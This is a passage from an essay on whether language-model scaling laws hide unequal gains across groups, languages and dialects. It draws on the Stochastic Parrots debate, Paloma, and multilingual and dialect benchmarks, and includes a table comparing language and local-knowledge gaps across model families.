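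A researcher can detect all of this by calculating the loss for each group separately, but that would not answer the stronger claim that no single measure of quality is valid for every group. *Paloma*'s test texts include posts from 4chan and from Gab, a social network popular with the far right. A model with a lower loss on those posts is better at predicting abusive text. This is useful for building a content filter, but the people the posts insult may not consider it an improvement in a chatbot.

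### Why more web text need not mean more diverse text

An earlier and better-known argument concerns the training data. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argue that a very large web dataset is not necessarily diverse, because each stage of collection leaves people out. Internet users are disproportionately young and from developed countries. In a 2016 survey, 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Surveys have found that between 8.8% and 15% of Wikipedia's contributors are women or girls. Harassment drives some people off large sites, and crawlers are less likely to find the smaller sites where they gather, since few pages link to them. Filters then remove more text. The list of banned words used for C4, for example, includes "twink", which also appears in ordinary conversation on sites that LGBTQ people built for themselves.

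The Reddit figures are directly relevant to the 2020 scaling law because Reddit users' votes selected the text used to train its models. The figures describe the people who chose the pages, but may not describe those who wrote them.

More text from the same sources still contains more of each group's writing. If a dialect made up 0.1% of the text, a training set the size of GPT-3's would contain 300 million tokens of it, and one the size of Qwen3's would contain 36 billion. A model could learn far more about the dialect from the larger set, even though that set is no more diverse.

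Bender and colleagues recommend choosing what to include instead of collecting everything and filtering it afterwards, and collecting only as much data as a developer has the budget to document. Goldberg (2021), in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, agrees with much of this but objects to the focus on size. He thinks the argument shows that "size is not enough", not that size is harmful. A small model trained on the same pages can be just as biased, and nobody has shown that a large amount of good text is worse than a small amount.

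Goldberg is right about bias, but documentation is a problem of size, since a dataset can become too large for anyone to describe properly. He also questions whether a language model should avoid learning slurs and stereotypes, because a model trained without them can't recognise them. Experiments by Longpre and colleagues support him, as removing toxic pages from the training data made their models worse at detecting toxicity. One reader replied to Goldberg that unfiltered web text is not a faithful record of how people use language either.

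### What the laws claim

Defenders of scaling laws can answer that the laws were never meant to measure fairness. Kaplan and colleagues predicted loss on held-out text and presented their constants as results for one collection of text. A formula can predict an average correctly without showing how the gains are distributed, just as a forecast of national income can be accurate without showing how many people are poor. On this view, the fault lies with people who treat a fall in loss as a benefit to everyone.

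This argument defends the curves well, but it is a weaker defence of decisions based on them. Diaz and Madaio also describe the laws incorrectly when they write that performance improves "superlinearly" with data, because the measured exponents imply diminishing returns.

Averaging can also make forecasts less accurate, so even developers with no interest in fairness have a reason to look at separate scores. *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025) points out that a validation set is a mixture whose parts may scale differently. *A Proposal for Scaling the Scaling Laws* (2024) uses a synthetic example to argue that averaging over such parts is a major source of wrong predictions.

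### Curves for separate languages and dialects

Defenders can also point out that loss is easy to report by group. *Paloma* takes equal-sized samples from each kind of text, normally at least 100,000 tokens, so that small categories are represented. One source is a set of tweets in African American English. *Paloma* also ranked six models by their loss on each source and found that no single source gave rankings that agreed well with all eight downstream tests. The paper cautions that the downstream rankings were themselves unstable.

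Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 models at matched compute budgets to track how performance gaps between test sets change with scale. Suppose each group's loss follows a power law without a floor. One group's loss starts at 2.0 and falls with compute at an exponent of 0.10, while another's starts at 2.4 and falls at 0.08. After a thousandfold increase in compute, the losses are about 1.00 and 1.38. The difference has shrunk slightly, from 0.40 to 0.38, but the ratio has grown from 1.20 to 1.38. Whether the second group is catching up depends on which measure a researcher reports.

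Separate curves for individual languages often fit well. *ATLAS* (2025) fits a law to each target language, with terms for how much the other languages in the mixture help it. *ShapleyLaw* (2026) does something similar and accounts for 98.5% to 99.8% of the variation in loss in a set of additional languages. Extrapolation is harder. The law in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) had a typical error of 0.037 on test configurations near those used for fitting, but 0.316 on a larger model. The larger error could easily hide the gap between two groups.

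These results show that scaling laws can describe more than an average. They do not show that the gaps close, and the evidence on that is mixed. In *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) collected more than 220,000 exam questions in 91 languages and translated each one into English. Larger open models were more accurate, but their regression gave no reliable evidence that the accuracy gap between the English and original-language versions narrows with model size.

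That regression pools models from different developers. Comparing the published scores within five model families shows a clearer pattern. In the table, the language gap is how much better models score in English on questions that have the same answer everywhere, such as mathematics. The local-knowledge gap is the difference, in the original language, between scores on well-documented facts about a region and scores on facts found mainly in local sources. Both gaps are in percentage points.

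| Family | Parameters, smallest and largest | Language gap | Local-knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4 and 27 billion | 9.2 → 4.0 | 14.4 → 21.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 8 and 32 billion | 9.6 → 7.3 | 22.8 → 19.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 and 70 billion | 16.3 → 10.1 | 8.9 → 20.1 |
| Aya Expanse | 8 and 32 billion | 16.5 → 13.0 | 7.6 → 18.5 |
| Apertus | 8 and 70 billion | 9.2 → 9.2 | 11.1 → 12.9 |

The language gap narrowed in four of the five families, while the local-knowledge gap widened in four. The widening may be partly because the smallest models scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing, which leaves little room for a gap. Even so, as models get larger, their understanding of a language seems to improve faster than their knowledge of what its speakers know about their own region. That is plausible if few training pages cover such facts.

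Romanou and colleagues also found that Gemini 3.5 Flash had the best average score, but that another model did better in 36 of the 91 languages. Only eight of those differences were statistically significant, so the average was a fair guide in all but a few languages.

The strongest reply to the critics is that larger models often improve on every kind of text tested, as Kaplan and colleagues found for books, Wikipedia and Common Crawl. In speech recognition, Chen, Tian and colleagues (*OWLS*, 2025) trained models with 0.25 to 18 billion parameters on up to 360,000 hours of speech in 150 languages, and found that scale helped with languages and dialects that have little data. But *Connecting the Dots* (2026) reports that error rates for minority accents in English sometimes rose by as much as 65% from one generation of speech recognition systems to the next. This is evidence for the weaker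 claim, though companies change much more than scale between generations. *Ticket-Bench* (2025), a test of AI agents in several languages, found that larger models were more consistent across languages in two model families and less consistent in three.

Studies of English dialects usually find that the performance gap shrinks as models grow but does not close. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) retested models in other varieties of English on MMLU questions they had answered correctly in Standard American English. In Singaporean English, a two-billion-parameter Gemma model got 21.5% of them wrong, compared with 10.0% for a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model and 11.2% for GPT-4o-mini. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, found weaker reasoning on questions in African American English in every model family and size tested, including GPT-5.5.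 The nine smaller models that Yang examined more closely were also less certain of the next token in 93% of the matched texts.

### Groups and measures nobody has defined

Comparing loss across dialects requires choosing a unit. Yang found that tokenizers split African American English into about 0.07 more tokens per word than the same content in Standard American English. Suppose 100 words make 130 tokens in one dialect and 137 in the other, and a model's total loss is 400 nats on both. The loss per token is 3.08 for the first and 2.92 for the second, so the model appears to do better on the second dialect only because its words were split into more tokens. Dividing by bytes instead avoids this problem but creates another when comparing languages whose scripts need different numbers of bytes for the same content.

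Diaz and Madaio's main reply is that separate curves require a list of groups and a suitable measure for each. Many communities, unlike languages, have no name or test set. Communities can form around a political issue and later dissolve, and people belong to several at once. Some vulnerable groups may not want anyone to collect their writing, even to check how well a model works for them.

This work on languages and dialects doesn't test the stronger claim, because it applies the same measure to every group. A test would let communities choose their own measures, as Diaz and Madaio suggest. Researchers could train a series of models on increasingly large samples of one dataset, have two communities rate the answers by their own standards, and fit a curve to each set of ratings. If one curve rose while the other fell, averaging them would require deciding how much each community's judgement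 should count. Diaz and Madaio offer no general rule for deciding this, and they warn against deferring to every group's values, since some are toxic.
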